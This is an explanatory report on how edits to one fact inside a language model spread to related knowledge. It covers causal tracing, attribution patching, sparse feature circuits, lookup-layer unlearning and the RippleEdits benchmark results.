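# Causal centrality of facts in language models and how edits and unlearning spread to related knowledge

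## What does it mean for a fact inside a language model to be causally central?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It learns many facts from the large amount of writing it is trained on, such as which country Rome is in. Developers sometimes want to change a fact because it is wrong or out of date, or because the model should not reveal it. Facts inside a model are connected, so changing one can change the answers to questions about others. The causal centrality of a fact, in the sense developed below, is how much a model's other answers change when its internal representation of that fact changes and everything else stays the same. Only experiments can show whether changes to the most central facts spread furthest, as one might expect, and the question is hard to settle because researchers measure several different things that could all be called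 centrality.

### Facts, weights and activations

Most of this research represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Rome, country, Italy). To test whether a model has the fact, researchers give it a prompt that the object should complete, such as "Rome is a city in the country of", and check how the model continues it. They usually try several wordings of the prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running state for each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers of two main kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers, also known as multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, process the information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large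 Language Model*). Both add their results to the running state. The model uses the final state at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token while processing a particular prompt. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they are the same for every prompt. Overwriting an activation therefore affects only that run, whereas changing the weights can affect how the model processes any later prompt.

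A single neuron (one number in an activation) is hard to interpret because it typically serves many unrelated purposes. So researchers often train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might respond to Texas and another to capital cities.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for a chosen fact. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that in practice an edit only replaces an undesired output for one prompt with a desired one. Ideally, the facts that follow from the new one should change too, and the rest should stay the same. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer shows chosen knowledge, such as sensitive information. Because unlearning doesn't supply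 a new answer, it is harder to say what should happen to related facts. For example, it is unclear whether a model that no longer gives Rome's country should still place the Colosseum in Italy.

### Ripple effects, wanted and unwanted

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "ripple effect" in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* for the set of triples that a model must add, modify or delete, beyond the edit itself, to reflect the state of the world after the edit. These are changes that ought to happen, but later papers also use the term for damage. *ChainEdit* (2025) distinguishes desired propagation from unintended side effects, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports separate rates for positive and negative ripples. The broader sense is more useful here,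 so a ripple effect means any change in other knowledge after an edit or unlearning. The change is wanted if it follows from the edit or unlearning and unwanted if it does not.

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether an edit changes the related facts it should and leaves others alone. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The new sibling must then have Prince as a sibling, because the relation is symmetric. The answer to "what are the professions of Prince's siblings?" may change, and so may the answer to a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it. A question that uses his full name, Prince Roger Nelson, should get the new answer too. But his existing sister should still be his sister, and his mother should still be his mother. The tests go no further than two steps from the subject or object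 of the edit, so they cover only some of the facts it could affect.

An edit can cause an unwanted change in a claim close in meaning to the edited one. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) uses the claim that a viper is a vertebrate. This claim entails that a viper has a brain, but it doesn't settle whether a viper is venomous. Editing it should therefore not change the model's answer about venom, even though both claims are about the same animal.

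### What "central" could mean

Causal centrality has no settled definition in this literature. Two searches of arXiv and one of the wider web for the phrase found no paper that applies it to facts or features in language models. The term could refer to any of four separate quantities.

Component importance is how much one layer, neuron or feature contributes to one particular answer. Its usual measure comes from causal mediation analysis, a framework for asking how much of a cause's influence passes through some intermediate step, the mediator. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, set it out as follows. Run the model on an input *x* and record some number *m*, such as the probability of the answer "Italy". Run it again on the same input, but force the mediator *V* from its natural value *v* to another value *v′*. The indirect effect is the difference:

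$$IE = m(V=v \mid x) - m(do(V=v') \mid x)$$

The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets a value that the model would otherwise have computed. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of *v′* strongly affects which components appear influential. For a neuron, *v′* could be zero, the original value plus noise, or the value the neuron would have had for another prompt. Whichever is used, the result concerns only one answer. An experiment can show that a layer is indispensable for recalling Rome's country without showing what else depends on that fact.

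The logical reach of a fact is the number of other facts that would have to change to stay consistent with an edit to it. Cohen and colleagues call this severity and expect it to be higher for facts about popular entities. It is a property of the facts, so one could in principle count it from a database without running a model.

Counting a fact's logical consequences is partly subjective, because a new fact can leave open what else must change. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which doesn't determine whether both are American, Canadian, or something else. Similarly, learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where he or she lives instead. They also cite the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian's "web of beliefs", in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than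 peripheral ones. The consequences of core beliefs are also the hardest to list. Nobody can list everything that would follow if the moon were made of cheese, for example. Consequences are easiest to count when there are few of them, so the count is least reliable for the facts that one would most like to call central.

Entanglement is overlap between two facts in a model's activations, weights or gradients (the directions in which training would push the weights), whether or not the facts are related in meaning. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) maps entanglement as a graph whose nodes are triples. An edge joins two triples when the cosine similarity of their representations, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, exceeds 0.7. Subjects with many connections become hubs, which according to the paper have the strongest "ripple potential". A hub may look causally central without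 being so, because cosine similarity is symmetric and dependence has a direction. For example, the Colosseum's country may depend on Rome's country without the reverse being true. Changing a hub might cause wide damage, but only an intervention can show whether other answers depend on it.

### A working definition

Testing for causal centrality in the strict sense requires intervening on one fact and measuring the effect on many others. This report uses the formula below as a working definition. The formula extends the indirect effect from one answer to a set of answers, and is not an established measure.

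$$C(f)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} D_{KL}\Big(p(\cdot\mid x_g)\;\Big\|\;p\big(\cdot\mid x_g,\,do(z_f=z_f')\big)\Big)$$

Here *f* is the fact under study, *G* is a set of other facts, and *x_g* is a prompt that asks for the object of fact *g*. The activations that carry *f* while the model answers are *z_f*, and *z_f′* is the value they would take if *f* had a different object. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D_KL*, measures how much replacing *z_f* with *z_f′* changes the model's distribution over answers, and is zero if the distribution stays the same. If the model does not activate *f* when answering *g*, there is nothing to replace and *g* contributes zero. The model's weights do not change.

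The score depends on which questions *G* contains. A fact that matters a great deal to twenty questions about Rome will score low if *G* contains a million questions about everything. The score also depends on where the representation is replaced. Swapping "Italy" for "France" wherever it occurs would measure the centrality of the concept Italy, because the swap would also affect facts about Milan and Naples. Isolating the fact about Rome requires replacing the activation only where it stands for Rome's country. Finally, a feature can score high without any fact depending on it in the intended sense. For example, removing a feature that keeps sentences coherent would disturb every answer.

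The closest published measure comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, they grouped sparse-autoencoder features that became active together into components for ten countries and three relations (capital, currency and language). For each feature in a country's component, they set the activation to zero, measured the divergence in the answer distribution and averaged it over the relations. When they removed the China component and amplified the Nigeria one, the model answered questions about China as if they concerned Nigeria. Such swaps worked 96% of the time on average in the country task, but only 83% when they used just the most influential feature. A concept's representation is therefore spread over several features, and *z_f* may have to be a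 group. They also left out features that are active across many contexts; in preliminary tests, removing those produced incoherent text, which is the grammar problem just mentioned. Because their measure averages over the relations of one concept, it does not measure how far other facts depend on the single triple (China, capital, Beijing).

In an earlier approach from 2021, Hase and colleagues took models of roughly 100 million parameters that judge claims true or false and updated the weights to flip each claim in turn. They then drew an arrow from the flipped claim to every other claim whose verdict changed, and called the result a belief graph. In a set of 10,444 claims, the most influential 5% each changed more than 390 others; in a second set of 8,642, they each changed more than 3,087. The number of outgoing arrows is a kind of centrality, and it is spread very unevenly across claims.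 But when Hase and colleagues inspected the connections, they could see no reason why some claims were connected and others were not. A weight update can change the verdict on a claim that never depended on the edited one, so the arrows show where an edit spread but not why.

### Rome moved to France

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Cohen and colleagues mention an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France, and note that the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in Rome would have to change too. The example uses six facts related to that edit and two imaginary models. Both models derive the language of Rome from its country. One also derives the Colosseum's country from Rome's, while the other stores "the Colosseum is in Italy" separately. The last two columns show what happens when an experimenter replaces the activation that represents Rome's country.

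| Fact | Should it change? | Model that goes through Rome | Model that memorised the Colosseum's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Rome, country, Italy) | the edit itself | replaced | replaced |
| (Colosseum, country, Italy) | yes | changes | stays |
| (Rome, language spoken, Italian) | yes | changes | changes |
| (Colosseum, city, Rome) | no | stays | stays |
| (Italy, official language, Italian) | no | stays | stays |
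| (Italy, capital, Rome) | unclear | stays | stays |

The logical reach of the edit is two. One could argue for three, since a country's capital normally lies inside it, but the edit doesn't determine what Italy's new capital would be. One could also argue for one, because the language spoken in Rome depends on when the city became French, which the edit leaves unspecified. If the border moved last week, people in Rome still speak Italian, but if Rome was always French, they presumably don't.

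Whatever the right count is, it is the same for both models, but their causal centrality differs. For simplicity, an answer scores 1 if the model's first choice changes after the edit and 0 if it does not. The first model gets 2 out of 5, or 0.4, and the second gets 1 out of 5, or 0.2. Before the edit, the second model answers all six questions correctly, so no quiz about Rome would have revealed the difference.

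A model's answer can also depend causally on a fact without depending on it logically. A model with no information about a particular chef in Rome might predict her mother tongue from the country Rome is in. Editing the model to place Rome in another country would then change the answer, although the edit doesn't logically imply anything about her mother tongue.

Real models reach answers both through intermediate facts and by direct recall, sometimes for the same question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento, so the model was using the state to find the capital. They also found a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin. The example is hand-picked, and they report that their method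 gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a model may have memorised that the next Olympic Games take place in Asia, in which case editing the host country doesn't change its answer about the continent.

A third possibility is that the model knows both facts but doesn't connect them in either way. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports experiments with invented people in which models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but failed when a single question asked for the birthday of the person's friend. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which the model retrieved the intermediate entity correctly, but its higher layers often did not use it. A logical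 link between two facts is therefore weak evidence of a causal link between them in the model.

### Two routes by which a change spreads

Changing one fact in a language model can change another answer because the model uses the first fact to compute that answer. For example, if a model finds the Colosseum's country by first looking up its city, an edit that places Rome in France also places the Colosseum in France. The change can also spread because the two facts share weights and representations. The same edit alters weights that may also help produce Italy's official language, so the model may answer "French" even though it doesn't use Rome's location to answer that question.

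The computational route does not always coincide with wanted changes, as the chef's mother tongue shows. Shared machinery may help spread wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* found that, for most editing methods, wanted propagation was higher where pre-training had left the parameters of neighbouring facts moving together. Harmful ripples were more frequent when the facts that should stay unchanged lay closer to the edit in the edited layer. As the paper notes, these are correlations across naturally occurring edits, so they do not establish that the overlap caused the spread.

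The working definition identifies the computational route, since it involves overwriting an activation without changing the weights. Editing and unlearning change the weights, and their effects can spread by both routes. These effects can also miss the computational route altogether. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found this with questions such as who is head of state of a given person's country of citizenship. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered about half of these questions from their own knowledge without writing out the steps. After fine-tuning (further training) on a new citizenship, they almost always stated the new country but answered only about 30% of the follow-up questions correctly.

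Shi then looked at the activation that represented "the person's country". In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second step finishes reading it, that activation was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases, compared with 23% before any edit. Shi next overwrote the activation at one of the layers where the second step is still reading it, replacing it with the original model's representation of the new country and changing nothing else. Accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose to about 0.55, from between 0.21 and 0.28 depending on the editing method. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one did not have this effect. The follow-up answer did depend causally on the person's country, but the weight edit had failed to change the representation it depended on. A fact can therefore score high on *C(f)* and still produce few of the wanted ripples when someone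 edits it.

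## How is causal importance measured, and does it show where to edit?

If a weight edit can miss the representation that other answers depend on, the location of the edit matters. Many editing methods measure how important each component is for recalling a fact, then change the weights of the highest-scoring ones. This assumes that the components most important for recall are also the best ones to edit, which experiments only partly support.

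### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls a fact. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct completion is "Seattle".

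1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token, with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

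Write *P* for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, *P*\* for its probability in the corrupted run, and *P*\*(*h*) for its probability when the experimenter restores the activation *h*. Then:

$$TE = P - P^{*} \qquad\qquad IE(h) = P^{*}(h) - P^{*}$$

The total effect, *TE*, is how much the noise lowers the probability of the answer. The indirect effect, *IE*, is how much restoring a single activation raises it again. Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one activation brings it back to 0.5. The total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.4. This is the indirect effect from the previous section, with the noised prompt as the input *x* and the clean activation as the new value *v′*. It shows whether restoring one activation is enough to bring the answer back, not whether the model needs that activation.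 If a model has two routes to "Seattle", an activation on one of them could have a high indirect effect even though the other route would have been enough.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects in the last layers just before the answer. Those were expected, since the model must have computed the answer by then, but the effect at the subject was new. At the last subject token, restoring only the contribution of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

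They then restored activations while keeping the feed-forward layers at that token fixed at their noised values. Activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers largely kept it, so the middle feed-forward layers must process the subject in some necessary way. They therefore proposed that these layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

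To test the proposal, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer, and tried it at many combinations of layer and token. Edits carried over best to new wordings when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, roughly where the traces were strongest. They took this result as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

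### Estimating the effect with gradients

Causal tracing needs a separate run for every activation it scores. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt already calls for 480 restored runs, and scoring individual neurons or features would take vastly more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it as:

$$\widehat{IE} = \nabla_{a} m\,\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\cdot\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

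Here *m* is a number that summarises the answer, such as the log-probability of "Seattle". The vector *a*_clean is the activation on the original prompt, and *a*_patch is the activation on a contrasting prompt. The gradient ∇*m* is the rate at which *m* changes with each number in the activation. Multiplying it by the difference between the two activations estimates the effect of replacing one with the other. The method needs one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass for the gradients, however many activations there are.

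Imagine an activation with only two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂. They are (8, 1) on the original prompt and (2, 3) on the other, and the gradient at the original prompt is (0, 0.5). The estimate is

$$0\times(2-8) + 0.5\times(3-1) = 1.$$

*a*₁ is eight times as large as *a*₂ and changes three times as much, but it contributes nothing, so a large activation is poor evidence of importance.

The zero gradient might mean that no later layer uses *a*₁. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that changing a direction that no later component uses cannot affect the output, so in that case the estimate is right. But the output might also be flat near 8 and change further away. Suppose *a*₁ adds 4 − *a*₁ to *m* when *a*₁ is below 4 and adds nothing otherwise. Lowering *a*₁ from 8 to 2 then raises *m* by 2, but attribution patching misses the whole effect because the slope at 8 is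 zero.

Marks and colleagues use a slower version that averages the gradient at ten points between the two activations. In this example, the slope is −1 at the four points that fall below 4, so the average slope is −0.4. Multiplying that by the change of −6 gives an estimate of 2.4, much closer to the true 2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a term for the curvature of *m*, which it identifies as the main source of error. This correction would not help here, because the curvature at 8 is also zero, but real models mostly use smoother functions.

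How much these errors matter seems to depend on the components. For the connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about double the exact effects. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for sparse-autoencoder features, except in the earliest layers, where they were too low. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. It is reasonable to use the gradients to shortlist components and then intervene on those.

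Exact interventions can also mislead if they alter only part of an activation. Suppose that no later layer uses *a*₁, that *m* is 0.5 × *a*₂, and that the two prompts give activations of (8, 1) and (2, 1). Replacing the whole first activation with the second doesn't change *m*, since *a*₂ is the same in both. But transferring only the part of the difference that lies along the direction (1, 1), which is (−3, −3), changes the activation to (5, −2) and lowers *m* by 1.5. The intervention has an effect even though the model doesn't use the difference between the prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes this illusion, in which a direction distinguishes the prompts because of one component and affects the output because of another, unrelated one.

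### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues applied these estimates to learned features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and rewrote each activation as a sum of features plus an error term for what the features missed. They then estimated the indirect effect of every feature and error term on a given behaviour, kept those above a threshold, and did the same for the connections between them. The result is a sparse feature circuit, a graph of the features that produce the behaviour.

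Their main test was whether the model follows grammatical agreement, for example by continuing "The teachers" with "are" rather than "is". To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of it, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few nodes from the circuit also destroyed the performance. But the model performed much worse without the main error terms, so the features alone do not fully explain the behaviour.

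The circuits were also useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced data it was only 62% accurate, because it had largely learned to detect gender. They then switched off the features in its circuit that a human judged irrelevant to the profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Here, a measure of causal importance did show where to intervene. But switching off a feature changes activations, not weights, so this result doesn't show that the same scores could be used to choose which weights to edit.

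### Where tracing fails to guide edits

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between tracing and weight editing fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues had built by pairing true facts with false alternatives. For each fact, they compared two numbers at each of nine layers. One was the tracing effect, the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the feed-forward activations around that layer. The other was the rewrite score, which measures how far an edit at that layer raised the probability of the false answer:

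$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}})-p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

A rewrite score of 1 means the edited model assigns the new answer a probability of 1. If facts are easiest to change in the layers identified by tracing, layers with a large tracing effect should have high rewrite scores.

Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

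Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing had much more to explain, yet the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative in an artificial task that copies the set-up of tracing itself, where the edit has to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

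The result also held for side effects. Editing the country of Paris should not change the country of Marseille, and the tracing effect was no better at predicting whether an edit would avoid such changes. This is early evidence against using component importance to predict unwanted changes to related facts, although it covers only similar subjects with the same relation and the same true answer.

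Meng and colleagues had seen a match between tracing effects and editing success because they compared averages over many facts. On average, middle layers have larger tracing effects and are good places to edit. But for many individual facts, Hase and colleagues found the strongest traces in layers 1–3 or 16–20, and ROME could still change those facts by editing layer 6. They suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, many layers could hold a given fact, and tracing shows only which of them happen to hold it.

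### Looking a fact up and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation by looking for the lookup stage of recall. In this stage, feed-forward layers add stored information about the subject to the model's representation of it, for instance that an athlete plays basketball. In the extraction stage, later components pick out the sport and turn it into the next word. They argue that causal tracing, attribution patching and similar methods favour extraction because these methods score components by their effect on the final answer.

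They located the lookup stage in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B), using two methods. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, whose answers are too varied for probes, they used path patching, which corrupts only the connection from one component to another. They first found the components that act directly on the answer, and then the feed-forward layers that most affect the answer through those components. Like causal tracing, path patching measures causal effects, but it follows them through an intermediate step.

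Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen components to give new answers. They compared the lookup layers, the components that causal tracing selected and a random selection, with roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters, and also fine-tuned whole models. When they edited facts about individual athletes, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, beating the alternatives by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. On CounterFact, these edits also carried over better to new formats and did slightly less damage to similar facts.

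Two further tests suggest that the other edits had left the old knowledge in place. In one, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. In the other test, probes could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the tracing-guided edits.

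The advantage did not extend to changing the sport of every basketball player at once, where most choices of components did about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the edits to individual athletes. On CounterFact, the models relearned almost nothing whichever components had been edited.

The two studies are compatible, and causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit in both. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edited model gives the new answer to the same question or a close paraphrase. Editing nearly any layer can achieve this, so knowing where the model recalls the fact adds little. Guo and colleagues tested whether the new answer survives a change of format or an attempt to bring the old one back, and found that the choice of components matters. They also picked lookup layers for a whole group of facts, or a few layers for a dataset, and did not test whether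 the best layer can be predicted for each fact. Their results therefore show that some ways of localising facts help with editing, but do not establish the fact-by-fact link between localisation and editing success that Hase and colleagues failed to find.

The running example shows why editing the readout can be fragile. Suppose an edit changes only the component that turns "Italy" into the next word after "Rome is a city in the country of". The model still represents Rome as Italian in its middle layers, and another component can read that representation when the question is multiple choice. The model might also use it to answer a question about the Colosseum. An edit to the lookup layers should change the representation that all these answers depend on. That ought to help produce wanted ripples, but Guo and colleagues did not test facts that follow from their edits.

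"Where is this fact stored?" can therefore mean at least three things: where a probe can read the fact, where changing an activation changes the answer, or where changing the weights permanently changes the answer. As of August 2026, most direct comparisons were between the last two. The probe results for athletes suggest that facts are easiest to edit where they are easiest to read, but researchers had studied this much less.

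### Representations that many computations read

A fact would be causally central if many later computations read its representation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, looks for representations of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, uses gradients as attribution patching does, but averages them over 1,000 prompts so that the result doesn't depend on one question. For each layer *ℓ* it computes

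$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect that a small change to an activation at token *t* has on the final layer at the same token or a later one, *t′*. Combining this with the model's output step gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "France" now or later.

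The experiment that comes closest to measuring centrality replaced one concept and tested the model on several questions about it. The researchers took prompts asking for facts about France, such as its capital, language and continent. For every question, they made the same swap of the France direction for the China direction in the middle layers, and the model answered for China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They also succeeded more often when the original concept had been strongly present along its direction before the swap. Such a swap alters only part of an activation, so the illusion described above is possible. The link between success and the concept's original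 strength makes it less likely, because an accidental effect would have little reason to depend on that strength.

The same directions matter for questions with an unstated middle step. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and swapping "spider" for "ant" along them changes the answer to 6. Over 50 such questions, these swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Feed-forward layers also amplify these directions about ten times as much as random ones. In a related experiment, the part of a middle step's representation along these directions accounted for only 10–15% of its variance, but swapping that part changed 61% of answers, while swapping the rest changed 28%.

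Much of the model's processing doesn't use these directions. Removing the ten most active ones at each token, over a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly changed scores on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions also fell, so recall and reasoning are only partly separate in this respect. This partial separation might explain why the edits in Shi's experiments changed direct answers but not the representation that later steps use. That is a conjecture, because the workspace experiments did not edit any weights.

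These experiments, like the country swaps by Deng and colleagues, concern whole concepts more than single facts. The lens covers only concepts that the model can express in one token.

### One answer at a time

Causal tracing, attribution patching and sparse feature circuits all start from a chosen answer and score the components that produce it, so they reveal little about a fact's causal centrality. The two imaginary models recall Rome's country in the same way, so causal tracing of that recall would give identical results for both, even though the fact is more central in one of them. To see the difference, an experimenter has to change the representation of Rome's country while the model answers a question about the Colosseum.

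Attribution patching could reduce the compute needed to run such a test on a large scale. One backward pass on the question about the Colosseum gives a gradient for every activation, so it could estimate the effect of every fact the model uses to reach the answer. The experimenter would still need to work out which activations carry which fact. The working definition of *C(f)* would also have to change, because it measures change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero and a first-order estimate would give every fact a centrality of zero. An experimenter could instead track the log-probability of the model's original answer, whose gradient need not be zero, and check the facts that score highest by intervening on them directly.

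## Do edits reach the facts that follow from them?

When Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023, models trained earlier were out of date about his team. An edit that corrects his team should also change the model's answers about the league he plays in and, presumably, the country he lives in. Until 2023, most tests of editing methods checked only that the model gave the new answer and that its answers about similar subjects stayed the same. Results on two benchmarks published that year, which also tested answers that should change as a consequence of the edit, showed that weight edits mostly fail to change these answers. Later tests on newer models gave similar results.

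### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They collected 2,000 facts too recent for older models to have learned, 1,000 facts about entities from ten bands of popularity, and 1,000 about entities with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They used the recent facts as edits without changing them. For the other two groups, they replaced each fact's object with one from another triple with the same relation, so an edit might make London the capital of France.

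To generate the test questions, the researchers chose 54 relations. For each one, they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. If a person's mother changes, for instance, so do the person's siblings, aunts and uncles. Applying these rules to Wikidata gave 19 to 27 questions per edit. In a manual check of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

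The questions test six criteria. The table illustrates them with the earlier example of Prince's new sibling, here named Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are the percentage of questions that LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered correctly. "Prompt" means that the prompt stated the new fact and the weights stayed the same.

| Criterion | Example | ROME, random | ROME, popular | Prompt, random | Prompt, popular |
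|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling | 54.3 | 22.0 | 71.1 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | Carminowe's profession is now a profession of Prince's siblings | 35.5 | 37.4 | 73.8 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a new sibling | 49.5 | 16.2 | 80.3 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has a new sibling | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
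| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister | 17.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged | 38.9 | 20.6 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

The two kinds of compositionality differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the first, the model has to find a further fact about Prince's new sibling. In the second, it has to work out that the question is about Prince before it can use the edit.

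Cohen and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Besides ROME, they used MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into local weight changes. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already had the other facts needed. When a model failed, it therefore usually had all the necessary facts, including the new one, but did not combine them.

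The overall averages make this failure look smaller because they include aliases, on which every method scored at least 86.8%. No method was best at everything. On GPT-2, MEND beat ROME at logical generalisation (39.1% against 26.5%) but did much worse on both kinds of compositionality. ROME's results improved with model size.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better. For LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average across the three groups of facts. GPT-3, whose weights the researchers could not edit, scored between 78% and 90% with the same prompt. But the model has the new fact only while it is in the prompt.

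ROME edits to LLaMA often changed its answers about related facts without making them consistent with the new fact. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 cases in which the model failed to give the answer that followed from the edit. It gave its original answer in only 20.5% of them, a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

### Do popular entities have more consequences?

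Logical generalisation was much worse for popular entities. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy was 53.8% on the random facts and 5.5% on the popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because edits to popular entities have more logical consequences. This would matter for causal centrality, since facts about popular entities are natural candidates for central facts.

But they did not measure logical reach, and their data give the idea little support. Popular subjects have more facts attached to them in Wikidata, 115 on average compared with 13 for the random group, but most facts about a person don't depend on any particular other fact. The number of generated questions is a closer, though still crude, proxy for the number of consequences. The benchmark has about 12.6 questions per popular edit and 13.4 per random one for logical generalisation and the two kinds of compositionality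 combined.

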